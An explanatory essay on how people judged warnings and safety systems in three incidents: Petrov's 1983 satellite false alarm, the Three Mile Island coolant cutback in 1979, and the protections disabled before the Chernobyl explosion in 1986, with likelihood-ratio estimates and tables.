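Relations with the United States were very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Two years earlier, when he was head of the KGB, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had started a large intelligence operation to look for signs of an American first strike. An attack was therefore more likely than in a calm year, and Soviet leaders were more ready to believe one was coming.

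### One launch, then four more

The first alarm came at about half past midnight, according to Petrov in *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized* (Lebedev, 2004). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the detection's reliability as "highest". Petrov told the BBC that he sat unable to move for a few seconds (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). The operators jumped up and looked at him. He said in an interview quoted by The Register (2013) that his staff then checked the equipment "on 30 levels" and every check came back normal.

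About a minute after the first alarm, the siren sounded again for a second launch, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The display changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. He describes the call in his own accounts, though popular versions often say he kept the alarm to himself. In one interview he said he called two minutes after the alarm, and in another he said it was no more than five. Votintsev remembered it as less than one.

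It is unclear whether Petrov had made up his mind before the second siren. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), he suspected a false alarm at the first launch and kept that view through the next four. If so, his famous argument about five missiles came later, because at first there was only one. A single missile looks even less like the start of a war than five do, but in the first seconds it is weaker evidence against an attack, because the rest of a real salvo may be about to appear.

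The next four launches could have been that salvo, or the same fault repeating itself, so they were not four independent confirmations.

### How sunlight looked like missiles

The designers had tried to prevent sunlight from causing false alarms. Each satellite watched the American missile fields from high above northern Europe, so it saw them at a shallow angle near the edge of the Earth. A missile that had climbed out of the lower atmosphere would stand out against black space. Forden and colleagues believe the sensors also had a filter for the infrared wavelengths that hot exhaust gives off most strongly. Cold air absorbs the same wavelengths, so the long path through the atmosphere would block most of the sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud. The drawback was that the satellites could not see a missile in the first minute or so of its flight.

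The satellite on watch that night was Cosmos 1382. At the moment of the alarm, it was in line with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun beyond it. Forden and colleagues suggest that there were high clouds over the base, above most of the air that would otherwise have absorbed the sunlight. Clouds normally scatter light in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer reported one launch after another.

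They call this reconstruction a guess, but others agree about the sunlight. Podvig's 2002 history attributes the false alarm to software that could not handle the sun's reflections. In *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, Shuster (2017) reports Petrov saying that a six-month investigation had found the same cause, which he compared to a child playing with a vanity mirror. Nobody in the control room knew this when Petrov made his decision, so it cannot have been one of his reasons.

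### Would anyone start a war with five missiles?

Petrov told the Washington Post, "When people start a war, they don't start it ..." (quoted in Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). He thought the United States had a thousand missiles ready. An American first strike would have had to destroy the Soviet weapons before the Soviets could fire them, and five missiles would have left nearly all of those weapons intact.

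The satellites should have detected most of a large attack within a few minutes. Suppose, as a guess, that only one in 50 real attacks would show five or fewer launches by then, compared with half of all false alarms. The likelihood ratio is then 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, which divides the odds of an attack by 25. The American faults had produced false warnings of anywhere from two missiles to 9,000.

The argument is weaker if the attack might be small. An accidental launch, an unauthorised launch or the opening move of a larger attack could each involve very few missiles. Russian commanders had to consider this in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on their radars to be a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. One Trident exploding at high altitude could have blinded the radars before the main attack. President Yeltsin took part in assessing the warning. Forden and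 colleagues think he was reassured because Russian satellites showed no launches from American missile fields.

The argument also fails if the satellites detect only part of an attack. Oko was not designed to detect submarine-launched missiles, so five launches from Montana could have accompanied many more from the sea. It was less likely to miss a massive launch from American soil. Podvig judges that it could detect one, but could not reliably detect individual missiles. If one real attack in five would appear as five launches or fewer, the likelihood ratio rises to 0.4 and Petrov's argument does little to establish whether the alarm was false.

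Petrov was also lucky that the fault showed only a few missiles. If sunlight reflecting off clouds had registered as two hundred, the number would have pointed towards an attack. The 1,400 simulated missiles on American displays in November 1979 would easily have met his test for a real attack.

### The faults of a new system

Petrov also distrusted Oko because its builders had rushed it into service. He had spent several weeks removing errors from its main computer, according to Chatham House. Only seven of Oko's first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosives that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and these destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed the explosives in 1983.

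The software errors were more relevant to Petrov's decision than the lost satellites, because a satellite that has blown up will miss an attack but will not raise a false alarm.

Knowing that the software was bad should lower the odds that an alarm is real. Suppose a real American attack would come once in a hundred years, and false alarms this serious would come once in ten years from a mature system but once a year from a new one. The odds that an alarm is real would then be 1 to 10 with the mature system and 1 to 100 with the new one.

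Petrov's distrust of the warning system would have applied equally to a true warning, as with any unreliable alarm. The number of missiles was a better reason to doubt the warning because a real attack would probably have involved a different number.

### When radar could have seen a missile

Several accounts, including Chatham House's and Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), list the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons. But radar could not have confirmed anything when he made his decision. The ground radars could detect missiles only as they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes after the satellites should have seen them. Two or five minutes after a launch from Montana, the radars would have shown nothing, just as they would have if there had been no launch, so the lack of a radar detection had a likelihood ratio of 1.

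The lack of radar detections began to matter about 15 minutes into the alarm. By 20 minutes, working radars would probably have detected several missiles heading for Soviet territory. If they would have missed such an attack only one time in a hundred, the fact that they detected nothing made it a hundred times less probable. Petrov told Lebedev that a mistake would have become obvious at about 15 minutes, and told the BBC that he felt relief after 23.

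The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere and could in theory have detected launches on American territory almost at once. According to Podvig, they never worked well enough to play a significant part in early warning. A lack of detections from them would therefore have been weak evidence against an attack, even at the right time.

### The visual operators and the thirty checks

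Petrov told the BBC that another group of operators had reported seeing no missiles, although he was instructed to rely on the computer. The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", but they may have been the people who watched pictures from the satellites' smaller telescopes, which Podvig describes as an auxiliary channel. Chatham House says that poor weather prevented any visual check. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) complains that Petrov said in some interviews that he was not allowed to use these operators' reports, and in others that their failure to confirm the launches helped him decide.

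If the operators had a clear view and would have seen a real launch nine times in ten, their report of seeing none should have cut the odds of an attack to about a tenth of their earlier value. The report was no evidence against an attack if cloud, darkness or glare hid the missile fields. The pictures would also have come from the same satellites as the alarm, so they were not fully independent of it, though a person might recognise a bright cloud that had set it off.

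Petrov's remark about the system's verification layers is harder to assess. He told the BBC that the alarm seemed too strong and clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checkpoints, and he was "not quite sure it was possible, under those circumstances". Chatham House says more firmly that the system could not technically have given its highest reliability rating in those conditions. In a common version of the story, the alarm instead seemed suspicious because it passed through the layers so fast.

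If that is true, it was an excellent reason, because a rating that a real missile could not have produced would be evidence of a fault in this particular alarm, whatever Oko's general record. But Petrov hedged the point when he made it thirty years later, and in the 2004 interview he said only that every level had reported normal operation. The thirty checks also all relied on one satellite's signal, so they could show that the computer had processed the signal correctly but could not rule out that it came from a cloud.

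Chatham House adds that Petrov compared the readings of other Oko satellites and that they matched the warning. A satellite in a different position would probably not have caught the same reflection, so matching readings would have been strong evidence for an attack and are hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation. Podvig's list of launches and failures implies that seven satellites were working that night. Each could observe the missile fields for about six hours a day, so on average fewer than two were doing so at once. The claim may come from confusing this comparison with the equipment checks.

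### Inference and luck

The table combines the reasons whose weight can be roughly estimated, using the assumptions above. It leaves out the visual operators and the reliability rating because the accounts conflict.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio (assumed) | Odds of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Serious alarm from a new system | – | 1 to 100 |
| Only five launches after a few minutes | 1/25 | 1 to 2,500 |
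| No radar detection at 5 minutes | 1 | 1 to 2,500 |
| No radar detection at 20 minutes | 1/100 | 1 to 250,000 |

If the tension of 1983 made an attack ten times more probable, the odds of one when Petrov telephoned were about 1 to 250. If one in five attacks would also have been small or partly hidden, the odds were 1 to 25. An attack was still improbable, but a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war was too high to dismiss.

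Petrov was much less confident. He later said he had put the chances at 50-50, and he told another interviewer he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, according to the Sun Journal. He also spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut". Such a hunch can reflect real knowledge, and Petrov had some basis for one, as an engineer who had been repairing the computer. But his superiors had no way to check it.

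Petrov told Shuster that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. This reason concerns the consequences of a mistake and has no bearing on whether the missiles were real. It is a very strong reason not to launch, because retaliation could not have stopped missiles already in flight, so a mistaken launch would have done far more harm than a few minutes' delay in answering a real attack.

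Petrov was making a report, however, and reporting a possible attack requires less evidence. If he thought an attack was as likely as not, it would have been most useful to tell his superiors that he doubted the alarm, that it might still be real, and that the radars would settle it in about ten minutes. They could then have taken precautions while they waited. Instead, he told them that the system had malfunctioned. That conclusion was reasonable on the evidence, but it was firmer than his own stated belief.

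Petrov's inference was sound, but it also involved a good deal of luck. The fault produced only a few false missiles, and Petrov, who was covering for a sick colleague that night, happened to think about how many a real attack would include. He said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that the others, trained to obey orders, would have confirmed the attack, though nobody can test that claim.

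### What the call changed

In heroic accounts, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, called the incident "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war" in a television interview quoted by Bright Star Sound. Soviet leaders did fear a surprise attack. In November 1983 the defence minister publicly acknowledged that they could not tell a NATO exercise from a real attack, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). A year after the alarm, the head of the KGB still said the agency's most important work was to avoid missing a real threat of nuclear attack.

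Some accounts give Petrov far more power than he had. Lebedev writes that he controlled a button marked "START" that would have set off an automatic and irreversible retaliation. Petrov told a Russian newspaper that there was a red button but nobody had connected its wires. Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general whom the PIR Center consulted, says there was never a button.

Podvig, who helped write the 2000 account praising Petrov's judgement, gives the main sceptical reading. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022), he argues that the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. Above Petrov's command centre were those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Officers at all three would have assessed the alarm themselves, and Podvig is certain that somebody would have recognised it as false.

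Podvig's second argument is that a warning alone would not have led to a Soviet launch. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. American forces could launch before enemy missiles arrived, but in Podvig's account, Soviet forces expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s they were preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A warning could lead at most to a preliminary command, which would make retaliation possible without ordering it.

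Other evidence supports the first argument. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov's account suggests the General Staff was already telephoning him for information. In that case his superiors knew of the alarm whatever he did, and his call added an expert's opinion that it was false. The radars also worked independently of him. If they had detected missiles at 15 minutes, the early-warning command centre could have overruled him with perhaps another 15 minutes left. A wrong call would have reduced the time to prepare, which was serious, but the country would still have had some warning.

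The PIR Center's article goes further and dismisses the episode as routine. Lata told its author that Oko was still on trial and had no role in decisions about retaliation. However, Podvig dates the start of Oko's combat duty to 1982. The article's account is also hard to reconcile with the reaction of senior officers. Votintsev hurried to the control centre, and the defence minister had what one semi-official history calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

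On the available evidence, Podvig is probably right that a confirmed alarm would not have led directly to a launch. His argument assumes that frightened leaders would have followed their procedures. Even then, the preliminary command would have carried some danger, because American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to retaliate, and the United States might have raised the readiness of its own forces. Podvig says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He still calls Petrov's decision commendable, because Petrov did not know either, and because it took courage to contradict a computer its designers were so proud of.

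The army's response to Petrov was inconsistent. Votintsev said he had noted Petrov's correct actions. Petrov said his superiors praised him at first but cooled once investigators found how many faults the system had, since rewarding him would have meant blaming its designers. He received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

### A second viewing angle

In 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit, above a fixed point on the Equator over the eastern Atlantic. It saw the American missile fields from a very different direction, so sunlight that dazzled one satellite would almost certainly miss the other. Operators could compare the two within minutes instead of waiting for radar. Forden and colleagues infer that the satellite was a response to the false alarm, and say that engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

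The new satellite had the same design as the old ones, so while it gave independent evidence about sunlight, it did not necessarily do so about a fault in the sensors or in software that both satellites relied on. It also helped only while both satellites were working. By March 2025, Russia's warning system seemed to be down to three satellites, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*.

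## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators cut back the emergency cooling

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from one of its two reactors. An emergency system automatically pumped in more. The operators thought the reactor already had too much water, so within three minutes they cut the flow by more than 90%. The water level fell below the top of the reactor's core, which overheated and partly melted.

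The automatic system at Three Mile Island was right, unlike the warnings that the American officers and Petrov faced. The operators cut back the emergency cooling it had started because they trusted another instrument more. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the cooling alone, even with the valve open. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, but the accident cost at least $1 billion.

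### The pressurizer, the relief valve and emergency injection

In this type of reactor, circulating water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The reactor water is far hotter than 100°C and stays liquid only because the plant keeps it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to this circuit. It holds water with a cushion of steam above it, which absorbs changes in volume as the water heats and cools. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top opens and lets steam out through a pipe to a drain tank. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can close a second valve, the block valve, to stop the flow. If the pressure gets too low, high-pressure injection pumps start automatically. At Three Mile Island they forced in about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water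 a minute.

No instrument measured the depth of water over the core. Operators judged it from the water level in the pressurizer because, according to Devanney's blog post *A Little Background*, their manuals and training taught them that a high enough level meant the core was full. But the pipe to the pressurizer dipped and rose again like the trap under a sink. If water boiled in the core, the steam could not get through this bend and instead pushed water up into the pressurizer.

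### How the core lost its water

At about 4 a.m. the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6 per cent as much as before, so the core still needed cooling.

The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. The pressure kept falling, and the injection pumps started at two minutes. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising. Two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shut off one pump and reduced the other, which left a flow of less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute after that, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer and the level rose further,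 so the operators started draining water from the system as well.

The reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of what the system held, at an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency cooling automatically supplied water at three times that rate, but the operators cut the flow to less than a third of the average loss rate.

Soon after 5 a.m. the big pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage and had switched off all four by 5.41. Somebody closed the block valve at 6.22, which stopped the leak. By 6.48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water. The operators did not restore a high flow of emergency cooling water until about 7.20, and then kept it on for only 18 minutes.

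### Why the system looked too full

Frederick told the commission that the rapidly rising water level had made him think "we were soon going to have a solid system". A system is solid when water fills the pressurizer completely and leaves no steam cushion. Water hardly compresses, so the pressure then becomes hard to control and may damage the equipment. Training taught operators never to let this happen. Devanney says that the simulator stopped if a trainee let the pressurizer fill. Mike Derivan, a former shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that an operator who broke the rule would fail the manufacturer's certification exam.

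The operators also thought that the relief valve had closed, because a lamp on the control panel had gone out. But the lamp went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve closed, so it gave no evidence of the valve's position.

In both cases the operators relied on an indirect reading, using the lamp to judge the valve's position and the pressurizer level to judge how much water covered the core. The pressurizer level was a good guide in normal operation, when all the water in the reactor was liquid. Once the water boiled, the gauge became misleading, because the steam that was emptying the core was also raising the water level in the pressurizer.

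### What level and pressure show together

The operators could have tested their belief by looking at the level and the pressure together.

| What is happening | Pressurizer level | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps are adding too much water | Rises | Rises |
| Water is leaking from a pipe | Falls | Falls |
| Steam is leaking from the top of the pressurizer | Rises | Falls |

Overfilling squeezes the steam cushion, so the pressure should go up. At Three Mile Island it was going down.

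Suppose an operator who has seen only the rising level thinks overfilling is 20 times as likely as an open relief valve. Suppose also that pressure falls while the level rises in 90% of open-valve cases but only 1% of overfilling cases. If the operator then sees the pressure falling, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, and the odds that the valve is open become 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1.

The operators could not reason this way, because their training covered only the first two rows of the table. It had taught them that level and pressure move together, both in a leak and in an overfilled system. The readings would seem about equally improbable in either case, so they gave no reason to prefer a leak. But readings that fit no known explanation are a reason to suspect that the true explanation is one not yet considered. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived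 at 4.45 and noticed the contradiction. He told the commission that he had never seen the level go off the top of the scale while the pressure was low.

The operators could have made another check without knowing about the third row. Water at the reactor's normal pressure boils at about 650°F (340°C), and the boiling point drops as the pressure falls. By comparing their temperature and pressure readings with a standard table of boiling points, the operators could have seen from about the sixth minute that the water in the reactor was hot enough to boil. From that point, a high level in the pressurizer no longer meant that the core was covered.

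### Other signs of a leak

The pipe leading from the relief valve to the drain tank was hot. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe was often close to 200°F in normal operation, so the crew had learned to ignore temperatures at which they should have acted.

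William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of about 230°F that morning, and the recorded data went up to 285°F. He thought the pipe was still hot from the valve's brief opening and would take time to cool. This was a reasonable explanation in the first few minutes. If he was right, the temperature would fall steadily, which the crew could have checked by looking again ten minutes later.

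They could also have closed the block valve as a test. If the relief valve was already shut, nothing would have changed, and they could have reopened the block valve. If the relief valve was open, the pressure would have started to recover, as it did after 6.22.

The operators treated most of the other signs as separate problems. At 4.11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. The drain tank was overflowing, and four minutes later a disc designed to burst under pressure gave way. Temperature and pressure in the building rose, so the operators turned on its fans and cooling equipment. A colleague in another building phoned to say that the sump held more than six feet of water. Frederick confirmed this on the computer and recommended switching off the sump pumps, because he did not know where the water came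 from and it might be radioactive.

That was a sensible precaution, but the crew needed to find out where the water was coming from. The sump gauge, the building's pressure and the pipe's temperature did not depend on the pressurizer gauge. Steam forming in the core could not have made all three readings wrong, and a leak would have explained them all.

### Over a hundred alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones, according to the President's Commission. Craig Faust, the other operator at the controls, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Some of the most relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several readings went off the scale.

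The plant's designers had recognised that too many alarms would be dangerous but never solved the problem. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the company did nothing.

A real but less important fault also distracted the crew just when they were deciding what to do about the injection pumps. Someone had left two valves closed on the emergency supply to the steam generators, and an operator discovered this only after eight minutes. The commission's investigators concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

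### Who closed the block valve?

Accounts conflict on how the leak ended. Frederick testified that the supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the block valve. He also testified that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, remembered asking about the valve in a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. Kunder did not know whether it was shut, so he sent someone to find out and was told that it was.

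If the new supervisor did suggest it, this is a good example of how a newcomer can help, because someone who has just arrived sees the current readings without having spent two hours explaining away the earlier ones. Rogers was not in the room, but he asked about one particular valve, which somebody could check.

However, a newcomer with the same training may miss the same thing. Kunder had come in an hour and a half earlier and found the readings strange, but did not work out what they meant. Closing the valve also did not correct the crew's other mistake. The reactor was now short of water, yet almost an hour passed before anyone restored strong injection.

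### The same mistake at Davis-Besse, 1977

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, almost the same thing had happened to Derivan's crew at Davis-Besse. A false signal cut off the water to one steam generator. The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notice *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977). The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC notice. The pressurizer level rose to its maximum, and the operators shut off the injection pumps.

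In Devanney's account, Derivan realised after about ten minutes that the water in the core must be boiling and pushing water into the pressurizer, but he still did not know why. At 23 minutes he heard that pressure in the containment building was rising. Only escaping steam could cause that, so he immediately told the crew to close the block valve. They still did not turn the injection pumps back on.

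The core was undamaged, but the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power and had much less heat to remove. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his colleagues in a memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it never sent them.

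Another engineer there, Joe Kelly, had already suggested new guidelines in November 1977. His colleague Frank Walters replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training. According to Derivan, who later found the full memo, Walters assumed that pressure and level would fall together in a leak. He judged Kelly's warning by that belief, even though the Davis-Besse readings had just shown the assumption was false.

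Others had recognised the problem without experiencing it themselves. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed rising water level with falling pressure, and his work reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. Neither organisation told the power companies. In the week before the accident, James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pressed his superiors about Davis-Besse without success, paid for his own flight to Washington and took the matter to two of the agency's commissioners, according to Devanney.

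Devanney also describes a similar failure in 1974 at Beznau, a Swiss plant with a reactor from another manufacturer, where the operators identified the stuck valve in three minutes. A commenter on the post attributes their speed to an indicator that showed the valve's actual position. If that is right, a similar indicator might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Did the crew only do what their training told them?

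Derivan accepts that the accident would have been trivial if the operators had left the injection pumps on, but he argues that their training told them to turn the pumps down in response to the symptoms they saw. Five licensed operators at Davis-Besse had agreed with the same decision, and about a dozen people at the two plants made or accepted it, so individual carelessness is an unlikely explanation. He says the rule was sound for a leak from a pipe full of water, but neither the manufacturer nor the rest of the industry understood a leak from the top of the pressurizer. He compares the operators to drivers whose simulator has taught them to steer the wrong way in a skid.

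*The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission, largely agrees. It accepts that leaving the emergency cooling on would have kept the accident minor, but says this does not explain the fundamental causes. It blames deficient training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on the earlier warning. Derivan complains that it still lists operator error as a cause and never plainly states that the manufacturer had misunderstood its own reactor. He suspects the investigators avoided saying so because of a coming lawsuit and because it would have cast doubt on other plants, but he offers no direct evidence of this.

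The finding that the core would have survived without the override does not settle whether the decision was reasonable. Frederick cut the flow less than five minutes into the accident, with alarms sounding, and he was following a rule his instructors had drilled into him. The falling pressure was a reason to hesitate, but few operators with his training would have done better.

The crew's later decisions are harder to defend. By 4.40 they knew that the sump held a large amount of unexplained water and that the containment building had been heating up. Derivan had the same training and had made the same initial mistake, but he identified the leak from the rising pressure in the building. He had fewer distractions, and he may have been unusually quick. Still, his example shows that an operator could work out the right answer from those readings in 23 minutes.

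The crew could also have saved the core without finding the leak. They could turn the pumps back up at any time, and an overfilled system was much less dangerous than a dry core. When they cut the flow, they could have decided to restore it if the pressure had not recovered in ten minutes. They would then have turned the pumps back up by about 4.15, long before the water fell below the top of the core.

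## Chernobyl, 1986: which disabled protections mattered

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its electrical equipment. By September the accident had killed 31 plant workers and emergency responders, and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people. In the best-known account, reckless operators switched off one safety system after another until nothing could stop the explosion.

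The operators disabled or weakened several protections, but investigators later concluded that this had little or no effect on the accident. Withdrawing too many control rods and running the reactor at far lower power than planned mattered more. The rods also had a design fault that nobody had explained to the operators.

At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back a cooling system that was already running. The Chernobyl crew disabled protections before there was any alarm to judge, so the risk depended on how long the protections would be off and what the plant would be doing during that time.

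### The first verdict and its revision

In August 1986, Soviet scientists told more than 500 experts in Vienna that "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the crew had caused the accident. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then took a week to write the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which largely accepted the Soviet explanation and described a series of "wilful violations of procedure".

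They warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. They also depended on the Soviet delegation, which had left out a great deal. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, the reactor safety specialist V. P. Volkov had written to the director of his institute in Moscow that the reactor's design, not the operators, had caused the accident. By the end of the month, a group of experts at the power ministry had listed faulty control rods among the causes. In June a government science council, chaired by the same institute director, attributed the accident entirely to the staff.

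The advisers revised their verdict in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, which also reprints two Soviet investigations from 1991. A commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg for the Soviet nuclear safety regulator produced the more critical one.

### The test

If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need time to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the pumps until then. The plant had tried similar tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985. The 1986 test was scheduled for just before the reactor shut down for maintenance, at a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts (MW), compared with 3,200 MW at full power.

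In this type of reactor, water cools the fuel and absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so when more water boils, the reaction can speed up and boil still more. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. After a cut in power, xenon gas builds up in the fuel and also absorbs neutrons, so operators withdraw rods to keep the reactor running.

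| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | The crew begin to reduce power |
| 14:00 | They isolate the emergency cooling; the electricity grid's controller in Kiev asks them to postpone the test |
| 23:10 | They resume the power reduction |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power falls unexpectedly to about 30 MW |
| 00:36 | They lower the setting of the steam-pressure protection |
| 00:43 | They block the turbine trip |
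| 01:03 | Power is steady at 200 MW |
| 01:23:04 | They cut off steam to the turbine and the test begins |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal excessive and fast-rising power |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm signals a burst fuel channel |

### Each protection in turn

The emergency core cooling system was designed to supply water if a large pipe broke. The crew isolated it at 14:00 on 25 April so that it would not start by mistake during the test. The approved test programme included this step and the plant's chief engineer had authorised it, so the IAEA's advisers concluded in 1992 that it was permissible. Shteynberg's commission counted it as a violation because another section of the procedures required the system to be ready whenever the cooling circuit was hot. Both groups agreed that isolating the system made no difference to the accident,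 since no signal to start it ever came.

The system stayed off for more than 11 hours, about nine of them while the crew waited for permission from grid controllers. Soviet experts had told the 1986 meeting that the test did not require isolating it. The added risk was probably small. If a serious pipe break happened once in 10,000 years of operation, the chance of one during those 11 hours would be about 1 in 8 million. The advisers objected mainly because the delay suggested that people at the plant took the loss of a vital safety system lightly.

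The turbine trip was designed to shut down the reactor automatically once both turbines had stopped. The IAEA's 1986 report said that the crew blocked it when the test began, and commented, "This trip would have saved the reactor." Later evidence showed that the crew had blocked it 40 minutes before the test, as the procedures required when the turbine was producing less than 100 MW of electricity. If left active, the trip would have inserted the same rods that the shutdown button inserted 36 seconds into the test. The IAEA's advisers later thought that the trip might well have destroyed the reactor too, only slightly sooner.

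A third protection guarded against low water in the drums that separated steam from water. The crew broke the rules by leaving it set to shut down the reactor when the water was 1,100 mm below the reference level, instead of changing the setting to 600 mm, as required at low power. The protection still worked at the lower level, so the 1986 report was wrong to say that the crew had disabled it.

The wrong setting may have mattered more than the other changes. The plant's records show the water passing the 600 mm mark at 00:34, so the correct setting should have shut the reactor down then, almost 50 minutes before the explosion. The advisers said this would not have affected the accident. Shteynberg's commission believed any emergency shutdown after about 00:30 would have damaged the core, but said further studies would have to confirm this. Nobody had calculated the core's power distribution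 between 00:28 and the accident. If the commission was wrong about the time, a shutdown at 00:34 might have prevented the explosion.

At 00:36 the crew lowered the setting of the steam-pressure protection from 55 to 50 kilograms per square centimetre, as the rules allowed. This protection was designed to stop the turbine, not the reactor, and the commission found that the change had no effect on the accident.

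The crew never disabled the automatic shutdowns for excessive power and for a rapid rise in power. These gave their signals at 01:23:43, but by then the rods had been moving for three seconds.

### Too few rods in the core

The operating reactivity margin measures how much neutron absorption the rods in the core still provide, expressed as a number of rods. The normal minimum at full power was 26 to 30. Running with fewer than 26 required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut down the reactor immediately. Engineers later used data recorded 34 seconds before the test to calculate that the margin had been about 8.

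The operators probably did not know this. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to take its measurements and produce a figure. Otherwise, the operators had to read the rod positions and add up their effects by hand. No alarm sounded when the margin was too low, and the procedures did not list it among the important operating parameters.

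The operators also misunderstood what the limit was for. They had learned that they needed enough rods in the core to keep the power evenly distributed, but nobody had told them that with fewer rods the reactor became more sensitive to steam, or that the emergency shutdown might not work. Calculations after the accident showed how much the shutdown depended on the margin.

| Operating reactivity margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown on the chain reaction |
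|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction |
| About 15 rods | Weak reduction in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Increase for the first eight seconds |

The crew's reactivity margin of about 8 rods was close to the last row. The alarm for a burst fuel channel came nine seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.

### A shutdown that raised the power

The shutdown could increase the power because of how the rods were built. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing section. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing section could slow it. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The effect was most dangerous when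 nearly all the rods started from the top, as they did that night.

Engineers had observed this in late 1983, while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's own Unit 4. In December the institute responsible for the reactor's science warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction. The chief designer told the other plants in 1984 that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit, and it would not have been enough because it still allowed a margin of only three to five rods. According to the IAEA's 1992 report, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

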